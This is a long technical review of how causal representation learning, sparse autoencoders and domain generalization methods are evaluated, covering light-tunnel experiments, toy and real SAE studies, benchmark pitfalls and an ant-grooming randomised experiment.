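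An error of 7.6 is about as bad as guessing. The spread of results in a later search over settings implies that some runs had an error of 10, which is possible only if the true graph has at least five arrows. Placing five arrows at random among the 20 possible positions gives an average error of 7.5, and the average is higher for a graph with more arrows.

Poorly chosen settings do not explain the drop. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of learning rate and penalty weights, and the average scores ranged only from 0.18 to 0.36. (Their table labels the score R², but the value at the original settings, 0.287, is almost identical to the reported MCC.)

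They conclude that contrastive CRL is highly sensitive to noise in the mixing process, and suggest that the noise makes interventions hard to detect. Sensitivity to noise is the best explanation of the results, but it is doubtful that the noise hides the interventions. The interventions shifted their targets by about seven to 20 times the standard deviation of the target's own random variation. Shifts that large should be visible in a noisy image, at least for the colours. The noise may instead interfere with recovering the smaller variations within each environment.

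Two further experiments could isolate the cause. One would add noise to the simulated images in small steps, first the same amount at every setting and then an amount that depends on the angles. The other would average many real photographs taken at the same settings. Averaging 100 of them would cut independent noise to a tenth but keep the reflections from the frames. If MCC recovered, the noise would be the cause.

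### Supervised training on the same images

A supervised network trained with the true settings as labels predicted the factors with an R² of 0.976 on the images made for contrastive CRL. It needed only 5,000 training images. On the images made for CITRIS, the method for sequences, its R² was 0.914. The images therefore contain the information that the unsupervised methods failed to extract.

The first figure, 0.976, is less impressive than it looks because the interventions cause most of the variation in the factors. If the images came equally from all six environments, an input with a random variance of 0.015 that shifts by 1.5 in one environment would gain a variance of 1.5² × 1/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.31 from the shift, which is about 95% of its total. A network that only identified the environment would then have an R² of about 0.95. By that estimate, a score of 0.976 means that the network explained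 about half of the variation within environments. Much of the MCC of 0.891 on simulated images could likewise reflect differences between environments.

The CITRIS images don't have this problem because their factors vary continuously over the full range, so the 0.914 result is better evidence that the individual settings are visible.

### Multiview CRL

Locatello's group developed the second method to recover, as a block, the factors that two views share and to leave out the rest. Its theory allows almost any smooth distribution of factors but requires smooth, invertible mixing functions.

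Gamella and colleagues used four views. The first is the camera image, which depends on all five factors. The second combines the current with the light readings taken before the second polariser, and depends only on the colours. The third and fourth are the readings of the two angle sensors. Like the method's developers, Gamella and colleagues specified which codes the method should treat as shared, so it did not have to infer them.

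Each row of the table gives R² for one pair of views, averaged over both views' codes. The values come from the part of the search over settings that used the main experiment's learning rate and batch size.

| View paired with the camera | Shared factors | R | G | B | θ₁ | θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and light readings | R, G, B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| First angle sensor | θ₁ | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
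| Second angle sensor | θ₂ | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The method recovered the colours fairly well but not the angles. The 0.64 for θ₂ in the first row could be a sign of contamination, but codes that contain only colour could also predict θ₂, because the angles are correlated with the colours in these data. Correlation does not explain the two scores of 0.38, because a code that contains θ₁ should predict it almost perfectly, whatever else θ₁ is correlated with.

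These low scores are surprising because the angle sensors' readings are almost exact linear functions of the angles. If the sensor code had kept the angle perfectly, an average R² of 0.38 would require an R² of −0.24 for the image code, which is worse than always predicting the mean angle. More likely, the sensor code lost much of the angle information too. Training rewards agreement between the views, so once the image encoder misses the angle, keeping it in the sensor code does little to increase that agreement.

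The networks were capable of the task. When Gamella and colleagues trained the same image encoder with labels, it recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993, and the sensor encoders reached 0.998. Even allowing for differences between environments, an R² of 0.993 implies that the image encoder explained most of the variation within them.

Performance was not noticeably better on simulated data, so noise is not the main cause. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the method failed to detect the angles' faint effect on the images. Learning without labels may also need a different architecture or many more samples than learning with them. Researchers could easily use the simulator to test whether more samples help, because it can produce any number of images.

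### CITRIS

CITRIS uses the order of events and assumes that each factor depends only on the previous time step. It also requires information about which factor someone intervened on at each step. Unlike the theory of contrastive CRL, its theory allows for noisy observations.

Gamella and colleagues recorded a sequence of 100,000 steps and trained on the first 80,000. Red and the first polariser wandered at random. At each step, green moved halfway towards red, and blue moved a quarter of the way towards green. The second polariser turned towards the first when blue was brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. At 70% of the steps, the computer also reset one of the five factors to a random value.

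The method sorts its 16 codes into groups, ideally one for each factor. A network then predicts every factor from every group. On 1,000 fresh images with independent factors, the average R² between a factor and its own group should be close to 1, and the highest R² between a factor and any other group should be close to 0.

| Data | R² with own group | Highest R² with a wrong group |
|---|---|---|
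| Real | 0.092 | 0.620 |
| Simulated | 0.120 | 0.636 |

The difference between real and simulated data is smaller than the variation between runs. This is consistent with noise not being the problem, since CITRIS is meant to tolerate it. The high scores in the last column show that the codes retained some information, as at least one factor could be predicted fairly well, but from codes that belonged to another group.

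Gamella and colleagues tried several changes, but none fixed this. They doubled the training time, changed the number of codes, used a simpler model of how the codes change over time and set the assignment of codes to factors in advance. They also searched 18 combinations of settings. Training diverged for four of them, and the best score with the right group was 0.193. The main experiment used the same number of codes, batch size and learning rate as that run, but its score was 0.092. The highest score with a wrong group was 0.207 in the search and 0.620 in the main experiment. The two sets of runs probably differ in some way that isn't listed, although both clearly failed.

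CITRIS has many parts that interact during training, and Gamella and colleagues could not tell which one failed. They suggest a simpler test with only the three colours as factors. If CITRIS passed it, the polarisers would be the likely cause of the failure.

### What the failures show

The researchers chose causal models for the inputs to suit each method. The experiment therefore tests the methods' assumptions about the mixing function, but not those about the causes. A factory or a climate system could violate both kinds of assumption.

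Gamella and colleagues argue that only failure is truly informative, because a method that fails on a simple optical system will probably fail on harder ones, while success would guarantee little elsewhere. The argument is strongest for contrastive CRL, which worked until real images replaced simulated ones. The other two methods failed even without noise. Their results are a reason for caution about using the existing code, but a better architecture, more samples or different training might still make these methods work.

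The abstract in the conference proceedings states that all three methods "fail to recover the underlying causal factors". This is too strong for the colours, and the paper's discussion, which calls the failures catastrophic, makes an exception for one multiview result.

### Problems with code

Gamella and colleagues found that public, documented and tested code was often missing, so they chose methods partly by whether the code was public or the developers would share it. They kept the original implementations where they could, and first ran each one on synthetic data like that in the method's original paper to check for mistakes in their set-up.

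Small decisions still mattered a great deal. Contrastive CRL failed completely when the random terms in the causal model had a non-zero average. In theory this should make no difference, because the mixing function can absorb a constant added to each factor. The failure must therefore come from the implementation or training, even though the method's main result on real images points to misspecification. The image encoder supplied with the code was also shallow, and a somewhat deeper one helped.

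For CITRIS, the researchers left out a score that its developers had used to choose the best version of the model during training. Calculating this score requires the true factors and an extra dataset, which a user would not have. Checks during training did not suggest that leaving it out had hurt the final result. The experiments took about 100 hours in total on a graphics processor, so other researchers could repeat them with modest computing resources.

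### A response about the scores

In a later paper from Locatello's group, Yao, Huang and colleagues cite the light tunnel study when warning that R² and MCC can mislead if factors are causally related. They do not rerun the experiment. Their warning is a good reason not to read the 0.64 for θ₂ as proof of contamination, but it does not explain the low scores, because dependence between factors usually makes recovery look better than it is. Their own score, T-MEX, would suit the tunnel well. One could hold the colours fixed, vary the second polariser and test whether the supposed colour codes change.

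### Later uses of the tunnel

Work from 2026 appears to have used the tunnel mainly for easier problems, in which the algorithm receives measured variables instead of discovering factors in images. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) uses it to test classifiers under a change of environment. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses it to identify which of 11 variables directly affect an infrared reading behind the polarisers. The correct variables are the three colours and two angles. FAIR, a neural method included for comparison, found none of them. Optimisation difficulties may be the reason, which would mean that they also affect methods that don't start from images.

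*CIDER-FM* (2026) uses the same dataset as Gamella and colleagues, but its task is to predict how a light sensor responds to the red LED while the polariser angles stay hidden. It compares seven combinations of training environments on the simulator, picks one, and uses it unchanged for the real measurements. This is a sensible use of a paired simulator because the real data are not used for tuning.

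*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer method on images, but uses a simulated robot arm instead of the tunnel. The method estimates how each intervention changes the probability of an image, then favours codes in which that change affects only the intended factors. The control met every assumption. Each of six joints had its own pair of interventions, and two cameras recorded every pose.

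After a simple rescaling of the codes, the typical error was about 19 degrees per joint. A supervised network had an error of about 22 degrees when 1% of the data was labelled, 16 degrees when 5% was labelled and 4 degrees when all of it was. The method therefore recovered individual joints without labels, but not precisely.

Acartürk and colleagues then used continuous video, in which interventions on one joint also moved the others slightly and the number of codes no longer matched the number of joints. With 32 codes and the causal penalty, the block meant to hold the joint angles predicted them with an R² of 0.61, compared with 0.23 without the penalty. But all 32 codes together reached an R² of 0.67 with the penalty and 0.77 without it. The penalty concentrated information about the joint angles in the intended block, but some of that information was lost overall.

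This second test measures recovery of a block, while the control measures errors for single joints, so comparing the two results does not show how much the violations worsen performance. The video test also violates several assumptions at once. Because the images come from a renderer, neither test includes the camera noise that probably caused contrastive CRL to fail in the tunnel.

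## Sparse autoencoders when features are correlated

A computer set every factor in the light tunnel, but nobody can do that inside a language model. The observations in a language model are activations, the lists of numbers the network computes for each piece of text. The latent factors are the concepts the network represents, called features. The activation at the word "Canada" may combine features for "country", "North America" and "starts with C". The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a common tool for separating such features without labels.

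### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a network can store more features than it has neurons, by giving the features slightly overlapping directions. One neuron then responds to many unrelated concepts. An SAE converts an activation a into a longer list of codes f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from those codes:

f = σ(W_enc(a − b) + c) and â = W_dec f + b.

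The function σ sets weak signals to zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one code adds to the activation. Training minimises the squared error between a and â while limiting how many codes fire, either with a penalty or by keeping only the strongest. Researchers read the texts on which a code fires to work out what it represents. They can also change the model's output by raising or lowering the code, which is called steering.

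Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on four assumptions. Each feature must be roughly linear, adding a fixed direction to the activation, and each text must contain only a few features. The SAE must have enough codes, and the right number of them must fire at once. Classical recovery theorems also require the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says this condition probably cannot hold in large language models, partly because their features are correlated.

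### Two features and one code

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied SAEs with fewer codes than there are features. Suppose "dog" and "poodle" are perpendicular features of length 1, and the SAE has a single code. In 30% of texts only "dog" is present, in 10% both are, and in the rest neither is. If the SAE encodes and decodes with the same direction l, which has length 1, it reconstructs an activation x as (l·x)l, with a squared error of |x|² − (l·x)².

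| Direction of the code | Error, dog only | Error, dog and poodle | Average over all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| dog + 0.3 × poodle | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| dog + poodle | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |

The pure code misses the poodle component completely. Mixing in a little of it adds a small error to the common case but removes over half of the large error in the rare one, so training favours the mixed code. If θ is the angle between the code and "dog", the average error is smallest when

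tan 2θ = 2 × P(both) / P(dog only).

In one of their training runs, "dog only" would correspond to 20% of inputs and "both" to 5%. The formula then gives a poodle weight of 0.24, and the trained code had a weight of about 0.25. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because poodles appear only with dogs, so the mixed code fires no more often than the pure one.

For features without such a hierarchy, the result depended on the correlation. If the second feature was twice as likely when the first was present, the code mixed the two under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. If it was half as likely, the code contained a negative amount of the second feature, regardless of the penalty. If the features were independent, the code did not mix them, and the offset b accounted for the second feature's average.

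An SAE with two codes recovered both features exactly in the correlated and anti-correlated cases, even with the weak penalty. So in this toy setting, correlation caused problems only when the SAE had too few codes. A hierarchy of features causes a different problem, called absorption, even when there are as many codes as features. For example, the "poodle" code also carries the "dog" direction, so the "dog" code can stay off for poodles, which reduces the number of active codes. A researcher using the "dog" code to find texts about dogs would miss the ones about poodles.

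### Adding codes to a real autoencoder

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of merging. They trained SAEs on two small open models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, then continued training each SAE with and without 64 extra codes. If an old code had merged two features and a new code took over one of them, the old code should lose that component. They measured how far the old codes moved along the directions of the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions.

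The movement was largest in SAEs with 4,096 codes or fewer and fell steeply as the number of codes grew, but it was still above chance at 65,536. In one example, a new code fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old code that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links. This matches the toy result, but it doesn't show that the old codes moved closer to true features, because a dictionary that was wrong for some other reason might also change when new codes were added.

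Their fix modifies the matryoshka SAE, in which nested groups of codes (for example, the first 128, then the first 512) must each reconstruct the activation on their own. This reduces absorption, but each inner group is a narrow SAE and so merges correlated features. The two faults push the encoder in opposite directions, so the researchers tried to cancel them out by giving the inner groups less weight. In a toy model with one parent feature and three equally frequent children, a weight of 0.25 gave almost perfect codes. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked perfectly. On Gemma-2-2b, making each group's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger group improved several benchmark scores, though not all.

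### Too few codes active at once

An SAE with enough codes can still merge features if too few codes are allowed to fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a toy model with five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two are active on average. One feature has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. An SAE with five codes recovered all five features when it was allowed an average of two active codes.

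When an average of 1.8 latents were active per input, the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct solution. Reversing the sign of the correlation reversed the sign of the mixing. The mixing grew with the strength of the correlation and disappeared when the correlation was zero.

The reason is again reconstruction error. Suppose that "dog" appears alone in 40% of texts and with "poodle" in another 40%, and that an SAE has two codes but can use only one at a time. The correct codes, one for each feature, give an average error of 0.4, because one feature is missing whenever both are present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that tilting the first code towards "poodle" lowers this to 0.15. If the second code could change too, the SAE could use one code for "dog" and the other for "dog + poodle", and the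 error would fall to zero.

Their theorem doesn't fully explain the experiment. It shows that a code gains from a positive mixture whenever two features sometimes occur together and one is left out, even if they are independent or anti-correlated. Yet the experiment found no mixing when the features were independent and negative mixing when they were anti-correlated. The mismatch probably arises because the theorem's simplified SAE has no offsets. An offset can supply the average amount of the missing feature, so a code gains only by predicting departures from that average, which it can do only if the features are correlated.

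A larger toy model had 50 features, 11 of them active on average. When only five codes could be active, the trained SAE learned mixtures of features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which here would favor the SAE with the wrong features. Allowing 18 active codes also produced mixtures, but many codes remained correct. Training still found the right features when it began with too many active codes and reduced the number to 11, but it never fully recovered when it began with too few.

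### Choosing the number of active codes in a real model

For real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of code directions. This similarity rises when codes mix in the same feature, and in the toy models it was lowest at the true number of active features.

The researchers trained SAEs with 32,768 codes on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. In both models, similarity rose sharply when fewer than about 200 codes were active. Scores on sparse probing, which predicts labelled concepts from a handful of codes, also peaked near 200. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. This is evidence that they use too few, but it doesn't establish 200 as the true number. In one layer of Gemma-2-2b, the similarity curve was almost flat over a wide range above 200, and its lowest point lay in that range. The researchers therefore relied on the bend in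 the curve, even though the minimum had been the right guide in the toy models.

An SAE may not have a single correct number of active codes. At 750 active codes, some codes seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate firing threshold for each code, did better at such high settings than SAEs with one shared threshold. An automatic search for the right number worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

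### Correlated concepts in real activations

*From Isolation to Entanglement* reports a more direct test that uses known concepts in real activations. The researchers generated 382,459 training sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then repeated sentences that combined positive sentiment with science until the two reached a chosen correlation. They did not change the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, so the correlation could affect only the SAEs and the probes, which are classifiers trained with labels.

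Probes had the highest MCC up to a correlation of 0.9, although their scores began to fall once the correlation passed 0.5. SSAEs, which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences, kept a steady MCC even when the two concepts always occurred together. As with pairs of images, knowing what changed between two examples provides information that is missing from the pooled data.

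DCI disentanglement was high for every type of SAE, but completeness was low. Most codes responded to one concept, but predicting a concept as well as possible typically took about ten codes. This splitting of concepts across codes is the opposite of the merging in the toy models. The small number of concepts may have made merging less likely.

The researchers then steered the code most correlated with each concept value by setting it to five times its highest training value. The score is the effect on the intended value divided by the sum of the effects on values of the other concepts. A score of 0.5 means the unintended effects added up to twice the intended one, though they were spread over seven to nine values.

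| SAE | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (sparsity penalty) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (strongest codes only) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE (differences) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Steering was unselective in every case, despite the high disentanglement scores. Correlation in the SAE's training data does not appear to be the main cause, because stronger correlation raised the score in four of the six comparisons. Interactions between codes don't explain it either, because steering two codes together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. Steering may be unselective because the code that detects a concept in the input is not the one that controls it in the output.

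### Benchmarks with known features

Two benchmarks from 2026 test SAEs on larger synthetic data. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 linear features with correlations and hierarchies. They deliberately trained SAEs with only 4,096 codes, too few to give each feature its own. The best type of SAE had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.88 when each code was used to detect its closest feature. Probes trained with labels reached an F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features.

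Strengthening the correlations lowered F1 only slightly, but they stayed weak throughout. The benchmark's formulas imply a typical correlation between the underlying variables of about 0.05 at the standard setting and less than 0.1 at the strongest, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature model. The hierarchies create much stronger dependence, and the researchers think the hierarchies and the overlap between feature directions hid the effect of the correlations.

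Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, report a much worse result on their own synthetic data, where three of four SAE types recovered only 7–9% of the true features despite explaining about 71% of the variance in the activations. On real activations, SAEs with partly random directions or firing patterns scored almost as well as fully trained ones, for example 0.69 against 0.72 in sparse probing.

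The standard tests for real models also have faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied three of them to synthetic SAEs of known quality. An SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether deleting a few codes removes an unwanted association. Scores on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether deleting codes damages only the intended classifier, had almost no relation to quality at the test's usual setting. Sparse probing scores matched quality much better, and a version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test in the audit.

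These results weaken the evidence for the reweighted matryoshka SAE, since targeted probe perturbation was one of the scores that improved. The estimate of 200 active codes has better support, because it is based on a probing benchmark with over 100 tasks. But Korznikov and colleagues' results suggest that even a good probing score may not show that the codes match true features.

### What carries over to real models

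The toy models predict the direction of several effects in real SAEs. Old codes change when an SAE gains new ones, the change is smaller in wider SAEs, and codes become more alike when too few can fire. The toy models cannot predict the size of these effects, because nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. Toy SAEs recover features exactly when they have as many codes as features, but this offers little reassurance about real SAEs. Even extremely wide ones seem to miss some features, so they probably always have too few codes.

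Defenders of SAEs mostly accept these failures and argue that better designs can fix them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that SAEs failed on their benchmark even though every feature was linear, so the failure there must come from the training method. This is a good reason to improve SAEs, but it doesn't show that features in real models are linear. Chanin and colleagues still consider SAEs promising because they need no labels and scale to millions of codes. Probes score higher, but they can only find concepts that someone has already labeled, so they can't replace SAEs for discovering unknown features.

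A more radical approach is to change the language model rather than the SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work that fine-tunes a model around a fixed SAE, so that the model's activations become sparse combinations of nearly perpendicular directions. Each activation then has a unique set of codes, and the model largely keeps its performance. However, the codes describe the fine-tuned model, and the original may have represented the same text differently.

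## Field data without full ground truth

Unlike the light tunnel, hospital X-rays and living cells come with no record of the factors behind them. Researchers with field data therefore can't compute MCC, R² or DCI and have to test something else they can measure.

| Test | What researchers need to know | What a good result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in an unseen environment | The correct labels there | The predictor does not rely heavily on features whose link to the label changed |
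| A treatment effect estimated from predictions | The true effect, from a randomised experiment | The errors do not favour the treated or the untreated group |
| The response to an untried intervention | The measured response | The model can extend or combine effects it has seen |

None of these tests compares a code with a factor, so a representation can do well on them without separating the factors. For example, codes for the sum and difference of cup size and camera angle support the same linear predictors as a separate code for each factor, so predictors using either representation would be equally accurate in every environment.

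Even perfect recovery of the underlying factors may also fail to improve performance. If an encoder for retinal photographs stores vessel damage and room lighting in separate codes, a classifier trained by ERM can still rely on the lighting and fail at a new clinic. Chen and colleagues built their simulator partly because a gain on real data does not show whether a method has captured causal factors or just correlations that are useful for the task.

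### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020 researchers had developed many methods for predicting well in new environments, but had tested them on different datasets and networks. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets and, in its first version, nine methods. DomainBed trains a method on all but one of a dataset's environments (for example, three of the four styles in PACS), tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each environment.

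The result can depend on settings such as the strength of an invariance penalty. DomainBed includes three ways to choose them:

- Hold back some images from every training environment and pick the settings that are most accurate on them. This is easy, but it rewards spurious features that work in all the training environments.
- Hold back a whole training environment. This is closer to the real task but leaves fewer environments to learn from.
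- Pick the settings that are most accurate in the test environment. A real user could not do this, although Behnam and Wang did so for their gains on photographs.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They found that carefully trained empirical risk minimisation (ERM) performed as well as the best specialised methods across the datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

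This finding does not contradict the identifiability theorems, because the datasets rarely meet the theorems' conditions. Three training styles satisfy the 2m + 1 rule only if a single factor varies between them, but a sketch differs from a photograph in at least colour, texture and shading.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's protocol does not settle whether networks may start from pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test environment. For example, if the test images are photographs, that environment is hardly new to a network pretrained on millions of photographs.

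### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Some newer methods score only slightly higher than ERM. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives these accuracies on PACS, in per cent, for each test style.

| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.2 | 76.0 | 95.9 | 77.1 | 83.8 |
| IRM | 83.0 | 74.5 | 95.8 | 71.1 | 81.1 |
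| CORAL | 85.2 | 76.6 | 95.1 | 77.1 | 83.5 |
| Fishr | 87.4 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 78.5 | 85.5 |
| DynMoE | 89.0 | 81.2 | 98.9 | 71.7 | 85.2 |
| SAGM | 87.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 81.0 | 86.4 |

IRM, the method with the clearest causal motivation, did worst. CORAL, which makes the codes' statistics similar across environments, was level with ERM. SAGM had the best average. It looks for network weights that can shift slightly without raising the error, and it does not require invariant codes. Its lead of 2.6 points over ERM is less than twice the combined uncertainty of the two averages. DynMoE, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network, beat ERM on three styles but lost by more than five points on sketches, so the choice between DynMoE and ERM would depend on the kind of shift a user expects.

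Invariance methods have worked better when one simple feature changes a lot. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested a version of Colored MNIST in which training on grey images gives the best achievable result.

| Training method | Test accuracy, 500 training images | Test accuracy, 2,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| Network trained to hide colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
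| Grey images | 82.0% | 93.0% |

More data helped every method far more than switching from ERM to IRM did. The paper argues that the subtler, higher-dimensional shifts in collections like DomainBed can weaken the conditions that let an algorithm learn to remove a spurious correlation.

### When ignoring a spurious feature lowers the score

Another possible reason ERM is hard to beat is that using spurious features may not lower accuracy in the test environments. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) ask whether accuracy in a new environment can replace a direct test of CRL. The idea is attractive because causal representations should withstand interventions. They show that accuracy is a valid proxy if the correlation between the label and the non-causal features reverses in the new environment, or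 if the non-causal signal becomes weak enough relative to noise.

A small model from Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, helps to explain the condition. With a single non-causal feature r, the outcome is

y = ax + sbr + noise,

where x is the causal feature and s is 1 during training but may change afterwards. (In this formula r helps to produce y, so "non-causal" here only means that its effect can change.) Let a = b = 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. A predictor that uses only x has an average squared error of s² + 1. One that uses both features predicts x + r, so its error is (1 − s)² + 1.

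| s in the new environment | Error using x only | Error using x and r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 (reversed) | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The predictor that uses the unstable feature performs best until that feature has lost half its effect. A benchmark with s = 0.75 would still rank the causal predictor last, despite a real shift between environments.

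One warning sign is a pattern called accuracy on the line. When researchers plot many models' accuracy on the training distribution against their accuracy in the new environment, the points often lie close to a rising line. When they do, features that help in training tend to help in the new environment too, so removing one lowers accuracy in both. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern disappears when a shift exposes reliance on spurious features, yet most of the leading datasets they audited still showed it.

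Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of the patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and a model learned to rely on the tube. If most of the test hospital's X-rays also show treated patients, a model that doesn't rely on the tube will score lower, even though it is safer for finding new cases.

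A similar dispute concerns tabular survey data. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that predictors using all available features consistently beat predictors restricted to causal ones. Machlanski and colleagues re-examined the three datasets with the largest gaps. In the income dataset, place of birth and race were classed as causal, but their relation to the outcome changed greatly between environments, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured causes were affecting the relation. This explains why the causal predictors did worse, but it also shows how hard it is to pick causal features in practice, even when every feature is already named.

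Someone who expects a correlation to last has good reason to use it, and a benchmark with accuracy on the line may be a fair test for them. But such a benchmark cannot show whether a method would still work if the correlation broke.

### Failures that an average can hide

Spurious features may still do harm on part of such a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 varied models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used an optimiser to search for a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse, and checked each subset on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the subset.

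| Test data | Examples | Size of subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour slides from one of two test hospitals | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife camera images | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Ordinary accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital system had a correlation of 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays, but −0.60 on the selected 77%. PACS has very few such images, so it is probably a poor dataset for detecting the benefits of removing spurious features.

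A search like this will favour unusual subsets, but the correlation stayed positive in random subsets, and the reversal on chest X-rays persisted when the search and the check used different families of network. Mislabelled images are a more serious concern. In a yes-or-no task, a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label, which would produce the same reversal. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues reply that the correlation is close to zero on the most misclassified examples, but this is weak evidence because nearly every model gets those examples wrong, so there is little variation to correlate.

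The subsets have some medical content, since a category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) appears in 68% of the selected X-rays, compared with 61% of the full set. The difference is statistically significant but too small to explain why the better models fail.

### Ants in a randomised experiment

A randomised experiment provides a different kind of check, because the true effect of a treatment is known even if the factors behind each image are not. For *Smoke and Mirrors in Causal Downstream Tasks*, Cadei, Lindorfer and colleagues (2024) filmed garden ants in groups of three. They treated one ant in each group with one of two types of microparticle, chosen at random, and measured how much the other two groomed it. After discarding one recording, they had 44 ten-minute videos, which they analysed at two frames per second (52,800 frames in total). Yao, Huang and colleagues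 later used these videos to test T-MEX.

Experts labelled all the videos, and their labels gave the reference value for the difference in grooming between the two treatments. Cadei and colleagues then simulated a laboratory that can label only some videos. They passed the frames through one of six pretrained image networks, trained a small classifier on the labelled part, and used its predictions to estimate the effect over the whole experiment. They varied the design to produce 6,480 models.

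Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model estimated the treatment effect. Some models with a balanced accuracy above 95% overestimated or underestimated it by up to 50%. For example, a classifier that is 95% accurate on 2,000 frames, 1,000 from each treatment, makes 100 errors. If it makes the same mistakes equally often in both groups, the errors cancel when the groups are compared. If all 100 are missed grooming in one group, that group's measured grooming rate falls by ten percentage points, which could hide a real effect.

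Several choices affected the bias:

- **Which videos the experts labelled.** With few labels, choosing videos at random gave estimates closer to the truth than choosing them by batch or by position under the camera.
- **The pretrained network.** The worst of the six, MAE, had learned by filling in hidden parts of images. Cadei and colleagues suspect that it mostly encoded the background, since the ants are small. When they chose labelled videos by position, the gap between MAE's representations of labelled and unlabelled frames was 2.8 times as large as with random choice. For the other networks the ratio was below 1.5.
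- **Rounding.** If a treatment raises the predicted probability of grooming from 0.3 to 0.4 in every frame, the average prediction rises by ten points. Rounding each prediction to yes or no turns both values into "no" and removes the effect. Across the 6,480 models, rounding made the bias significantly worse.
- **The rule for choosing a model.** In the setting closest to practice, the model with the best validation accuracy underestimated the effect by 18%. Choosing the model with the least biased effect on the validation videos reduced this to 11%.

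These are faults of ordinary representations, because Cadei and colleagues could not find a CRL method whose assumptions fitted the experiment. Interventional methods would require controlling the grooming itself. Multiview methods need pairs of images known to share the same behaviour, which nobody can form without labels. Most of the theory also covers only continuous factors, while grooming is binary.

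Yao and colleagues later applied the VREx penalty to the same data, treating each video as an environment. When the labels came from only a few of the videos, the average bias with ERM was 100% of the true effect, and a penalty weight of 100 reduced it to 20%. Much larger weights made both bias and accuracy worse.

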